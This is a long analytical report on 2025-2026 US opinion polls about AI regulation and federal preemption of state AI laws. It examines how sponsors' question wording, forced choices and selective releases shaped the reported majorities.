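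Common Sense Media's poll combined a fairly direct question with a good deal of message testing. The release only paraphrases the direct question, reporting that 59% opposed a provision in the budget bill that would stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Rascius reported that 25% supported it. Echelon also read out statements and asked people whether they agreed, and the release put one of these results above the 59% figure. In that result, 81% agreed and 11% disagreed with a statement that AI is exciting but risky and that Congress shouldn't "force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade".

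Hardly anyone would say they want to force someone onto the sidelines, and the poll offered no statement for the other side. People also tend to agree with statements put to them. The poll's own numbers give some idea of how much this inflated the result. Agreement with the statement was 22 points higher than outright opposition to the provision, and 28 points higher among Republicans (78% agreed and 50% opposed). Since 25% of voters supported the provision and 81% agreed with the statement, at least 6% must have done both, and among Republicans at least 9%. A senator who quoted the 81% as opposition to the moratorium would be counting some of its supporters.

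The other statements worked the same way. Voters agreed by 77% to 13% that states "should have the right to make laws about technology" and that Congress should not take it away. They agreed by 81% to 12% that Congress should not ban state laws "when it comes to protecting kids' safety and privacy online". Another item included an argument for agreeing, and 70% said Congress should not prohibit state rules because that could roll back protections for children. Echelon also offered a choice between protecting children online and generally avoiding regulation to help growth, and 86% chose protecting children. These items fit Common Sense Media's mission, and several state AI laws do protect children. But the moratorium would also have stopped states from enforcing laws on hiring or lending software, and the statements did not measure what voters thought about those.

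The release also reported that 52% of voters said the provision made them less likely to support the budget bill, and only 15% said more likely. Many Democrats already opposed the bill, so their support could hardly fall further, even if they answered "less likely." Tavern's question on whether a vote to block state laws would change support for a member of Congress has the same weakness. On that question, 46% said less likely and 30% said more likely.

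### How the TechNet questionnaire reached 76%

The numbered questions Morning Consult published from its June poll for TechNet begin with the direction of the country, Trump's performance and respondents' own use of AI. The next questions cover who was leading the AI race and how concerning it was that adversaries such as China could be winning it. Morning Consult then asked whether respondents agreed that a single national standard is important "so that America can set standards for the rest of the world", and 63% agreed, 16% disagreed and 22% had no opinion.

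Respondents reached the central question only after that. It asked them to choose between "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence" and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies around artificial intelligence". They preferred the national policy by 71% to 29%.

Respondents had to choose a side. Every other question in the survey had a "don't know" or "unsure" answer, except the opening one on the country's direction and the three choices between national and state rules. One question earlier, 22% had expressed no opinion on a national standard. If that group then split evenly, removing them would leave about 60% for a national policy and 18% against. If they all picked the national policy, removing them would leave 49% to 29%. A national policy would lead either way, but it might fall short of a majority.

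Making respondents choose is defensible, because people who say "don't know" often lean one way and a forced choice reveals it. But a pollster can offer two opposing statements and still accept "not sure", as Tavern did.

Nine more items followed before Morning Consult repeated the choice.

- Respondents heard that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills that year. They then said how concerned they were that this "fragmented system" would make it harder to beat China. Some 67% were concerned.
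- Reminded of the 1,000 bills, they reacted to five statements. A national standard helps startups compete with bigger companies (68% agreed). Making it easy for startups to innovate helps keep China from overtaking America (62%). Fifty changing sets of state laws would make things harder for smaller companies (69%). Individual states should not control AI development for everyone else (63%). National standards will be crucial across state lines and can still leave states room to protect their own residents (70%).
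- Asked which approach would create more American jobs, 73% chose one nationwide set of rules over "fifty different sets of rules", again with no way to decline.
- After hearing an argument about startups and conflicting laws, 67% were concerned that startups would struggle.
- Finally, 69% agreed that state and local authorities may lack the knowledge to find security vulnerabilities and should not set national security standards.

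Only the question on conflicting laws included an argument for the states, telling respondents that some people say federal regulation is too slow and states should lead. That argument was 17 words long, while the startups' side got 58. Respondents could still say only how worried they were about startups.

The bill count is accurate but easy to misread. A policy memo by the Institute for Family Studies (2026), which opposes preemption, uses data from the tracking service MultiState to report that legislatures enacted 136 of 1,136 AI-related bills in 2025. Only 26 of the new laws directly regulated AI companies. A respondent who heard "over 1,000 different bills" and then "50 different, changing sets of state laws" could easily imagine several times more regulation than actually existed.

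Morning Consult then told respondents that people sometimes change their minds during a survey, and asked the same question again "after learning more". This time, respondents favored the national policy by 76% to 24%. In the weighted sample of 2,065 people, 88 more chose it than the first time.

The sequence of arguments therefore moved the result by about four points. The November survey repeated the exercise with twelve items per respondent between the two questions, including new ones on security threats, and the result rose from 71% to 75%. The additional arguments did not produce a larger shift. Critics are right that TechNet's method led respondents toward its answer, but the effect was small, and most of its majority existed before the arguments began.

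The results do not show two parts of the order effect. The questions on China and the praise of a national standard came before the first choice, and Morning Consult did not give a random half of the sample the choice without them, so the 71% already includes any effect they had. The four-point shift is also a net figure. Some people may have moved towards the states while more moved away, or some may have changed their answer only because the pollster suggested that people do.

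### What TechNet announced

Both times, TechNet headlined the later, higher number and left the 71% out of its key findings. In its June release, TechNet said that 76% preferred a national policy "after hearing about options for regulating AI development". They had heard a good deal about the drawbacks of one option. (The same release gives the sample as 2,056, with two digits swapped.)

Some summaries also make stronger claims than the poll questions did. Respondents agreed that state and local authorities "may not have" the knowledge to identify vulnerabilities, but TechNet's June summary reports that they agreed states "do not have" it. Respondents also agreed that fifty sets of laws would make it harder for smaller companies to develop AI. According to the summary, this patchwork would also "entrench big AI developers", a phrase that is not in the question.

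The November release, from TechNet (2025), contains a bigger error. Its subheading says that Americans overwhelmingly prefer Congress, "not individual states or other entities", to lead on AI policy. Morning Consult had asked whether Congress, the President or someone else should make the decision on AI laws, without listing the states as an option. Congress got 49%, the President 17% and someone else 14%, while 21% had no opinion. Congress had a clear lead over the President, but under half of voters chose it, and the question didn't directly measure support for the states.

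The November questionnaire also included an experiment on wording. About half the sample was asked about the statement that individual states should not control AI development for the rest of the country, and 64% agreed. For the other half, "large states like California or Texas" replaced "individual states". Agreement was 60%, and disagreement rose from 17% to 23%, a larger increase than chance would normally produce between groups of about 1,000. People may like the two states, or the names may have made "control" sound less plausible. A campaign can use such a test to decide which phrase to leave out of its advertisements.

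### One polling firm on both sides

Less than four weeks after TechNet's second survey, Morning Consult interviewed registered voters for the Tech Oversight Project. They were told that Trump had recently signed an order restricting states from making their own AI laws. They were then asked whether states should be able to make these laws "so they can address local needs and concerns" or be prohibited from doing so "so that companies don't face a patchwork of regulations". The question gave one reason for each side, and the patchwork reason was TechNet's main argument. Voters favored letting states make their own laws by 57% to 24%, and 18% were not sure.

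The contrast rules out the polling company as the cause. Both surveys interviewed registered voters online, and each had about equal numbers of 2024 Trump and Harris voters. But the questions differed. Voters could choose TechNet's national policy without explicitly giving anything up, while those who chose the patchwork argument in the Tech Oversight Project's poll also had to say that states should be "prohibited from passing laws on AI".

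This question was also slanted. By December Trump's name would have put off many Democrats, and respondents had just been asked whether his White House dinner for technology executives gave those executives undue influence. But YouGov got almost the same 57% a month earlier without naming the president, so the result does not seem to depend on him.

### How the same voter can give both answers

The simplest explanation is that most voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, as 73% did in Echelon's poll for Common Sense Media. TechNet's poll made respondents choose between one national policy and fifty state policies. Someone who wanted both could choose the national policy because it sounds like the one that guarantees federal rules, yet still oppose a bill that stops states from regulating AI.

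Many voters must have both opposed the moratorium and preferred a national policy. If 59% held the first view and 76% held the second, at least 35% held both, since the two shares add up to 135%. Using TechNet's first result, the minimum is 30%. This assumes that Echelon in May and Morning Consult in June sampled the same electorate without error, but errors of a few points would still leave a large overlap.

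The word "development" in TechNet's question also matters, because most people would take it to mean how companies build AI, while the moratorium also covered how people use it. The Institute for Family Studies listed state laws that the moratorium would block, including a Utah law against advertising to users of mental health chatbots and bans on pornographic deepfakes. A voter could want one national policy on building AI models and still want their state to punish people who make such deepfakes. TechNet's November release left out "development" when it reported that 75% wanted "a single national AI policy".

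Neither side told respondents whether federal rules would exist. The proposal before Congress the week of TechNet's poll would have removed state rules without replacing them, and opponents emphasized this. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* includes the objection that without a plan for a federal response, a moratorium would bring "the worst of both worlds". TechNet's respondents nevertheless chose a national policy as though one were available. The voters polled by YouGov and Echelon did not hear that federal rules might follow, and some of them might have accepted losing state laws in exchange.

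Tavern's survey for Demand Progress is the only one of the seven that tested that exchange. It first asked about a bill to prevent states from regulating AI, and voters said by 52% to 35% that states should be allowed to make their own laws. It later asked voters to choose between a single national standard that states could not add to and a federal minimum that they could. Voters preferred the minimum by 53% to 34%. Tavern then tested the industry's best offer, a federal standard with transparency requirements for major AI companies in return for blocking state rules. Voters still preferred to let states add their own rules, by 56% to 31%.

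Tavern began interviewing on 24 November, the day Morning Consult finished TechNet's second survey. Morning Consult offered voters a choice between a single national policy and fifty separate policies, and 71% chose the national one. Tavern also let voters choose federal and state rules together, and 34% chose a single national policy. On those figures, about half of TechNet's majority would have preferred something else, or said they were unsure, if Morning Consult had offered those options.

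Tavern's later questions are weaker evidence than its first one. The number of people answering fell from 2,257 at the start to 1,529 for the choice between a national standard and a minimum, and to 1,468 for the transparency question. The toplines include no explanation, but the decline is gradual, so people were probably abandoning a long questionnaire, and those who stayed may care more about politics. By then they had also answered three questions on the party fight over the NDAA. An industry group would not have started with the survey's opening questions, which asked whether technology companies can be trusted to put safety first (70% distrusted them) and whether they have too much influence (78% thought so).

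### Trump voters, Republicans and the undecided

The Institute for Family Studies wrote in November that majorities "across parties" rejected blocking state AI laws, but only a plurality of Trump voters did, with 43% opposed, 25% in favour and 32% unsure. Harris voters were opposed by 70% to 14%. The June figures in the institute's press release were similar: Trump voters opposed the moratorium by 44% to 23%, with 33% unsure, and Harris voters by 65% to 14%, with 20% unsure.

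Republican opinion is less clear in the other surveys. Echelon found Republicans against the moratorium by 50% to 31%, which suggests a fairly settled view. In Tavern's poll, they favored letting states make their own laws by only 47% to 41%. If Republicans made up 38% of Tavern's sample, as they did in the Tech Oversight Project's poll, Tavern surveyed about 850 of them, and a six-point lead is about the largest that chance alone would produce.

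Republicans changed sides when asked to choose between a single national standard and a federal minimum, preferring the national standard by 46% to 38%. The prospect of federal rules may have made preemption acceptable to them. Or they may have rallied to their party, having just answered three questions that described preemption as a Republican plan Democrats wanted to stop. The survey can't separate these explanations. On the transparency question, which also came after those three, they leaned back towards the states by 44% to 40%. Republican support for a national policy looked firmer in TechNet's November poll, at 76% compared with 72% among Democrats, but that poll offered neither a middle option nor a "don't know" answer.

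Differences in the share of undecided respondents explain some of why the opponents' polls varied in how lopsided they were. In YouGov's November poll, 57% opposed blocking state AI laws, 19% were in favour and 24% were unsure. In Tavern's poll a few days later, 52% were opposed, 35% were in favour and 12% were unsure. Opposition was similar in both, but support was higher in the poll with fewer undecided people, so opposition led by three to one in YouGov's poll and three to two in Tavern's. Different samples and the mention of a military bill may have contributed. But the pattern suggests that many people with no opinion are open to the industry's argument, and Trump voters are the most likely to have no opinion.

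Demand Progress announced the results in *Poll* (2025), a press release of 5 December aimed at the Democratic leaders in Congress, Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer. It reported that 70% of Democratic and 79% of independent voters wanted the two leaders to oppose preemption. It omitted the 52% to 35% result, which came from the survey's fairest question, and everything about a federal minimum.

The 79% figure for independents should not have been published. According to the toplines, Tavern put that question only to the 747 respondents who had identified themselves as Democrats. The "independents" among them must be people who called themselves Democrats in one question and counted as independents by some other measure. The overall percentages imply that they were roughly one in eight of the group, or about 90 people, with a margin of error of about ten points, yet the release presents them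 as independent voters in general. When Tavern asked all respondents whether states should be allowed to make their own laws, independents said yes by 54% to 34%, a solid but much smaller majority.

### What a careful staffer could conclude

A legislative assistant will often get only one side's list of polls. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, published *Years of Polling Show Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* while Congress was considering the NDAA provision. The compilation cites Common Sense Media's numbers at length but omits TechNet's June survey, which was several months old by then. It also lists 7% of respondents in the AI Policy Institute's January poll as wanting no regulation of AI, when they had preferred a system that puts the rules on users. TechNet's releases also omit the other side's polls.

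The firmest conclusion from the seven polls is that a bill that only stops states from regulating AI is unpopular. Three polling firms that did not use TechNet's format found this for three sponsors, and Morning Consult found it for a fourth. The share in favour never rose above 35%. The result also held for YouGov's question, which made no argument and used no emotive language beyond the word "block".

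A staffer could be almost as sure that voters want Washington to act. TechNet's 71% overstates support for removing the states, but it would be hard to explain if people disliked federal rules. In Tavern's survey, 86% wanted developers to meet minimum national safety standards before releasing new models, including 82% of Republicans. A federal minimum that lets states add their own laws would upset few voters. The direct evidence for that is two questions late in one advocacy group's survey, plus the 73% in Echelon's.

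It is unclear whether a strong federal law would make preemption acceptable, especially among Republicans, whose answers shifted from question to question. No poll asked voters to weigh a specific federal law, with its actual requirements, against the state laws it would cancel. TechNet or its opponents could have paid for that question. Until someone does, members of Congress are misusing TechNet's poll if they cite it as proof that three-quarters of Americans support preemption, and misusing the other polls if they cite them as proof that Americans reject any national standard.

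## Do the majorities hold up under neutral sponsors and harder questions?

Advocacy groups and trade associations wrote the questions behind most of the poll majorities on AI presented to Congress in 2025. Universities, news organisations and general-purpose pollsters also surveyed Americans about AI over the same period, but they were not trying to pass or stop a bill. Their surveys are a useful check, although neutral sponsors can write lopsided questions just as easily, especially on a subject few people have thought about.

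### How a question can produce a majority

Many respondents have no opinion on AI policy until a pollster asks for one. Quinnipiac University, which runs national polls by phoning randomly generated numbers, found in April 2025 that 34% of adults felt they knew "just some" about AI and 17% "hardly anything" (Quinnipiac University, 2025). In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two groups made up 53% of adults, even though the share using AI tools for research had risen from 37% to 51% in a year. People who have never considered a policy have to base their answer on the question itself, so a phrase about bioweapons or China can strongly influence what they say.

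Ignorance does not seem to explain people's caution, though. In the 2026 poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

Some of the measured support for regulation may come from acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with survey statements whatever they say. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey that asked 1,099 adults to rate two opposite statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" averaged 4.90, and the same statement with "oppose" averaged 3.40. Consistent answers would add up to 8, since someone who marks 6 for the first should mark 2 for the second, but the averages add up to 8.30. If acquiescence raised both averages equally, it added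 0.15 points to each, about a sixth of the distance between 4.90 and the neutral midpoint of 4.

That modest effect suggests that Echelon's statement about forcing states "to sit on the sidelines" scored 22 points above the same poll's direct question on the moratorium mostly because of its slanted wording.

A poll can also inflate a majority by offering only a weak alternative. When Quinnipiac gave people three options for handling AI-generated images and audio in political ads, 38% wanted a ban, 45% wanted advertisers to disclose the use of AI, and 11% wanted no regulation. If the only options had been a ban and no regulation, many of the 45% would presumably have chosen the ban, and a campaign could have announced that a large majority wanted to outlaw AI in political ads.

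What people read before a question can change their answers too. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed 815 people before and after they read about AI. Most read several pages of neutral explanation, which described AI in human terms for some readers and avoided those terms for others. This difference in wording had little or no effect on their views. The other 97 read articles about catastrophic risks, including a passage comparing AI's potential power with that of nuclear weapons, and their views shifted substantially. Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey read much less, and the text mentioned benefits as well as dangers, so it probably moved them less. A sponsor who supplied only warnings could expect a bigger shift.

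The last common device is to leave out "don't know". The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, counts unsure respondents and refusals in its percentages, which lowers the share for every other answer. TechNet left out "don't know" when it asked people to choose between one national policy and fifty state policies, and some neutral sponsors also give people little room to decline.

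### What sponsors with less at stake found

Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that works on American competitiveness in technology and so has little obvious interest in finding that the public wants to slow down. The survey's main question on AI rules named a drawback of each answer. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

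The word "maintain" probably raised support for safety rules a little by making them sound like the existing state of affairs, and Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind. But large majorities of Democrats (88%), Republicans (79%) and independents (79%) favored the rules. In the same survey, 79% of adults called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% must therefore have wanted both American leadership and the rules, which undercuts the claim that voters who worry about China will want deregulation.

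Advocates like to quote a bigger number from the same survey, the 97% who agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. But a company that publishes its own safety policy could cite that number as fairly as a campaign for a new law could, because the question didn't cover who should write the rules. When Gallup asked about that, 54% chose the government, 53% chose companies working together and 16% chose each company for itself. The shares total 123%, so people could pick more than one, but at least 43% of adults must have wanted rules without choosing the government to write them.

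Fox News found a similar split on speed with a different method. A Democratic and a Republican firm conduct its polls together, drawing voters at random from a national voter file. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten of 1,001 registered voters polled in mid-December favoured a careful approach to managing AI's risks. Only two in ten preferred rapid advancement, even though the question included the industry's strongest argument for it, staying ahead of countries like China.

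| Survey | What respondents chose between | For caution or more regulation | Other side | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, April 2025 | whether government is doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 15% | 16% |
| Vigers and Lall, for Gallup | safety rules at the cost of speed, or speed at the cost of rules | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Balara, for Fox News, December 2025 | a careful approach, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 | 2 in 10 | almost none |
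| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | whether government is doing enough to regulate AI | 74% | 13% | 13% |

Quinnipiac's question favours regulation because it let people say the government was doing enough or not enough, but gave no natural answer to those who thought it already did too much. The five-point rise over the year is more informative, since both polls had this flaw.

Support is less lopsided when neutral pollsters ask how much regulation people want. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens in the spring whether AI should be more regulated, without presenting arguments for either side. Three-quarters said yes, but only 48% wanted it "much more regulated", while 27% chose "somewhat". Another YouGov survey with the same question found 41% for "much more" and 30% for "somewhat". In an April 2025 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll, 58% agreed that the government should strictly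 regulate AI, including 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*). So although seven or eight in ten people support "more regulation", only about half the public seems to want a great deal more.

The same Massachusetts poll found that 56% worried AI would threaten the future of humanity, but that does not mean most people expect extinction. In the 2023 survey that Bullock and colleagues used, agreement that AI "is likely to cause human extinction" averaged 3.86 out of 7, slightly on the side of disagreement. People can worry about a disaster they consider unlikely. The two-thirds who told Bryson Gillette that extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI may have thought extinction was unlikely.

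### Agreement on caution, disagreement on who decides

The Fox News poll of December 2025 also asked voters who should regulate AI, and no answer reached a third. The technology industry got 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24% and the president 11%, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. Three weeks earlier, TechNet reported that 49% chose Congress, but its question did not list the states or the industry. Adding those two options appears to have halved Congress's share.

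Women and younger voters were among the groups most in favour of a slow pace, but both also leaned towards letting the industry oversee itself. It would be hard to satisfy both preferences with a single bill. Their support for self-oversight may reflect a belief that engineers understand the technology better than politicians do, more than trust in the industry.

In May 2026, Fox changed the question to let people assign responsibility to several bodies at once. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 54% gave the industry a great deal of responsibility, 51% the federal government and 39% the states. The December question had forced people to rank institutions that many of them wanted to share the work. Gallup found a similar pattern on testing. When it asked who should check AI systems before release, 72% chose independent experts,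 48% the government and 37% each company. A bill that relies on outside experts might therefore be more popular than one that gives the job to a federal agency.

The two Fox polls also show why results for small groups deserve little weight. In December, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to favour a careful pace. In May, they were much less likely to put protecting the public ahead of innovation (66% against 88%). The questions differed, and the mention of China in December may have pushed older voters towards speed. A member who had built a message for young voters on the December result would have had to withdraw it in May.

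### The Maryland survey: hearing both sides first

The most demanding of the neutral surveys came from the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland's School of Public Policy, which questioned 1,202 adults for about 20 minutes each from 30 July to 7 August 2025. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the method as a public consultation survey. Respondents read a briefing, then the best arguments for and against each proposal, before giving a verdict. Experts from each side of the debate reviewed the text beforehand.

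The survey's main weakness is that its sample came from opt-in panels. The researchers tried to remove careless respondents. One check, similar to Pew's, asked people what they had done in the past week and included winning an Olympic gold medal and getting a licence to operate a submarine as possible answers.

The full questionnaire, Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the most space to a proposal on AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. These programs would have to pass a test by the government or an approved third party before anyone could use them. Respondents read five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternation, and rated how convincing each one was.

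Between 77% and 84% of respondents found each supporting argument convincing. The strongest reaction was to a real case in which software that states used to detect benefit fraud wrongly accused thousands of people; 47% found that argument very convincing. Majorities of 59% to 69% also found the opposing arguments convincing. The most successful was that federal officials could build their own political bias into the tests, an argument that 73% of Republicans found convincing.

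Respondents then rated the proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 labelled "just tolerable", and had to say whether they favoured or opposed it. The process was similar for four other proposals, except that the one on audits had no separate arguments.

| Proposal | Rated 6 to 10 | In favour | Republicans | Democrats | Independents | In favour, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before AI programs make major decisions about people | 70% | 79% | 84% | 81% | 63% | 81% |
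| Government audits of such programs already in use | 70% | 78% | 82% | 78% | 65% | 77% |
| Disclosure of training data when the government asks | 65% | 74% | 77% | 76% | 61% | 72% |
| Labels on deepfakes shown to the public | 74% | 80% | 83% | 81% | 65% | 83% |
| No deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 74% | 80% | 83% | 78% | 75% | 84% |

We don't know how the arguments affected people's opinions, because the researchers asked for those opinions only after people had read the arguments. They could have measured the effect by having a random half of the sample judge the proposals without any arguments. The comparison with 2024 doesn't measure it either, since it shows only that opinion was stable.

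Indirect evidence suggests that the opposing arguments did little to reduce support. If 69% found the warning about biased officials convincing and 79% still favoured the tests, at least 48% of adults accepted the objection and backed the proposal anyway. A month later, Demand Progress also asked about requiring proof of safety, without mentioning any drawbacks, and 76% of adults were in favour. The two proposals differ in scope, but support was no lower among people who had heard five opposing arguments, which suggests that public support for testing does not depend on hiding its costs.

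When respondents had to choose, 79% favoured pre-use tests, but only 70% rated them above 5 and 15% called them just tolerable, so roughly nine points of the majority probably came from people who merely tolerated the tests. Independents were the least enthusiastic. Among them, 52% rated the tests above 5 and 46% rated disclosure of training data above 5, which a headline of "61% of independents in favour" would conceal.

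The survey covers software that sorts people and deceptive images, so campaigners cannot use it as evidence of public opinion on superintelligence. The briefing did mention that some experts fear highly capable AI could become uncontrollable, while others think this fear is exaggerated, and it said the survey would return to long-term concerns. The survey then asked about a treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision. About 74% favoured the treaty, down seven points from 2024.

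### The AI Policy Institute tests its own framing

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an interested sponsor, ran a similar test. It questioned 1,007 likely voters and varied the way it asked about federal oversight to see whether the majority held. The panel came from Cint, one of the companies that had supplied the Maryland sample, so the two surveys may have the same biases. The institute also mentions a 2023 test in which YouGov repeated some of its questions and got similar results. That is reassuring about the panel, but YouGov used identical wording, so the test could not show whether the wording was fair.

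In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions, and the opposing answer never got more than 24%. These results are evidence that no single phrase creates the majority. But the questions described different policies, from testing by government experts to company safety standards set in Washington, so the 19-point spread reflects differences in both wording and policy.

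The institute says its central questions included the counterargument to regulation, but the full wording in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that only some did. The most lopsided question did not. It asked people to choose between mandatory guardrails, which 78% chose, and "no regulation", which 8% chose. The guardrails option mentioned bioweapons and AI that evades human control, and neither option mentioned cost, delay or foreign competition. The three questions that gave a sentence from supporters and another from critics before asking for a yes or no found 59%, 65% and 71% support. Those figures are better for a sceptical audience, and they are still large majorities.

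The lowest result is also odd, because 59% of voters supported the existing arrangement, in which AI companies let government experts test their models, while 71% supported a bill that would force companies to test. One explanation is that voters, like Gallup's respondents, were reacting more to who does the testing than to the testing itself. Support for the existing arrangement was lowest among Democrats, at 56%, and the government experts worked under the Trump administration.

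The institute used a much easier format for three statements about control, which asked only whether people agreed.

- Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it (82% agreed, 8% disagreed).
- There is a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI, and Congress should ensure that someone addresses it (84% to 7%).
- The most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch" (86% to 6%).

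All three statements scored higher than any of the eight oversight questions. Acquiescence, the tendency of respondents to agree with statements, explains some of the gap, and the lack of any counterargument probably explains more. The second statement also combines a factual claim with a demand, so someone who doubted the danger but didn't object to Congress looking into it had to agree or disagree with both.

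Some of the report's summaries favour the sponsor. One heading says that every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but the toplines show 61% of them supporting government-led standards and 62% supporting required safety review. The report also describes preemption as the weakest proposal, because only 16% said that states should not regulate AI. In the same question, 20% wanted states to set their own rules and 50% wanted them to do so "until Congress passes federal legislation". The institute adds the 20% and the 50% and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. TechNet could instead add the 50% to the 16% and say that 66% would accept states giving way once Congress has acted.

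### Do voters want a ban?

The institute's survey is most useful for judging claims about prohibition, because it tested the same ban in two comparisons. The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

| Contest | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
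| Temporary ban or mandatory guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Mandatory guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

At least 42% of voters chose a ban over no regulation but abandoned it when the alternative was a set of binding rules. The institute, which campaigns for caution, reads the 63% more as a rejection of no regulation than as a call for prohibition. The same reading fits its January 2025 poll, which offered only a ban or no regulation.

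Support for banning new data centres fell less than support for banning more powerful AI when respondents were offered a compromise. Given a choice between a new data centre in their community with no AI rules and no new data centres at all, 57% chose no new data centres. When the data centre came with AI guardrails, 38% of respondents and 44% of Democrats still chose none. Overall support for the data centre ban therefore fell 19 points, compared with 42 points for the ban on more powerful AI.

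Campaigners could answer that 82% of the same voters agreed that smarter-than-human AI should wait until companies can control it, which sounds like a conditional ban. At least 48% of voters must have both agreed with that statement and preferred guardrails to a ban, but these answers can be consistent. The ban offered to voters would have stopped any system more powerful than those of June 2026, while the statement concerned only machines smarter than humans. The guardrails option also included preventing AI "from evading human control", so a voter who wanted proof of control could reasonably expect the guardrails to provide it.

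That leaves open the central question of the Future of Life Institute's campaign. Its survey found 30% against ever building superhuman AI, and the AI Policy Institute found 21% for a broader but temporary ban. Neither survey included a choice between a ban on superintelligence alone and strict licensing, and people who reject a general freeze might accept one on a technology that nobody has yet.

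Rating policies one at a time doesn't show which ones people would choose over others. In the 2023 survey, banning AI smarter than humans scored 4.66 out of 7, almost as high as slowing AI down through regulation, because respondents didn't have to choose between them.

On this evidence, an advocate can say that most voters would rather stop more powerful AI than leave it unregulated, and that four in five think companies should have to show they can control it first. Saying that most Americans want a ban would go too far. Voters seem more comfortable with a regulator that can refuse a particular system. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, 80% supported federal authority to block a risky system.

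### How much do voters care?

Salience is the hardest thing for advocates to prove, because a member of Congress can accept all these majorities and still expect nobody to vote on the issue. Polls do find widespread concern. In December 2025, Fox News found 63% of voters extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. In May 2026, 40% called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and 37% called it very urgent. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue and 15% expected it to become less important.

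Each of those questions asked about AI alone, so the answers show little about how voters rank it against other issues. A voter can call several issues extremely urgent in the same interview, and can expect AI to matter more in future without thinking it matters much now. To measure salience, a pollster has to ask people to rank issues or to name the most important problem in their own words. None of the 35 questions in the institute's June questionnaire did either, although a high ranking would have been the most persuasive number the institute could give a member facing re-election.

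Advocates have instead asked about candidates. According to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), 76% of voters, including 71% of Republicans, prefer a candidate in their district who supports regulating AI because the risks are so large. The question includes a reason to agree and leaves out almost everything else that separates candidates in a real election, above all their party. Republicans who would like a Republican candidate to support regulation may not be willing to vote for a Democrat who does.

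Quinnipiac's data suggest why the concern may be shallow for many people. In March 2026, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete, and 10% were very concerned. 47% of adults thought AI affected their daily lives only a little or not at all. Voters tend to punish politicians for things that have happened to them, and AI had not yet affected many people much.

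Weakly held opinions usually drift, but most of these have held steady or moved in one direction. Support for the five domestic proposals in the Maryland survey changed by no more than four points between 2024 and 2025, although support for the weapons treaty fell by seven. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% in the year to March 2026. The share of workers who feared losing their own jobs rose too, from 21% to 30%. Older voters, who turn out most reliably, were also the most likely to call regulation urgent in the Fox poll of May 2026, with 84% of those over 65 saying so.

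Low salience also protects members who vote for regulation. If few people will change their vote over AI, a member who supports safety testing risks little at the ballot box, and the large public majority on that side makes the vote easy to defend. But shallow support cannot outweigh a strong reason to vote the other way, such as pressure from party leaders or a major employer in the district.

Local effects of AI may be the exception. Quinnipiac found adults opposed to an AI data centre in their community by 65% to 24%, and 72% of the opponents gave electricity costs as a reason. People notice higher electricity bills even if no pollster asks about them, and they know which officials approved the data centre. A House member is therefore more likely to lose votes over a data centre than over superintelligence.

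## How do congressional staff treat a poll paid for by an interested group?

An advocate with a poll offers a congressional office information about its own voters, which senior aides say they value. Research suggests they need it, because their guesses about public opinion are often badly wrong. It is less clear whether they would use it. In one experiment, state legislators who received survey results voted differently from colleagues who did not. In another, the great majority never looked at the data. Academics supplied the data in both experiments, whereas an advocacy group would also have to overcome suspicion of its sponsorship.

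### How well aides know their voters

Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, provide the best evidence on Congress itself. In August 2016 they emailed the top policy aides in every House and Senate office, usually the chief of staff and the legislative director. They got replies from 101 aides in 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6%. Democratic offices employed 43% of senior aides but supplied 54% of the replies.

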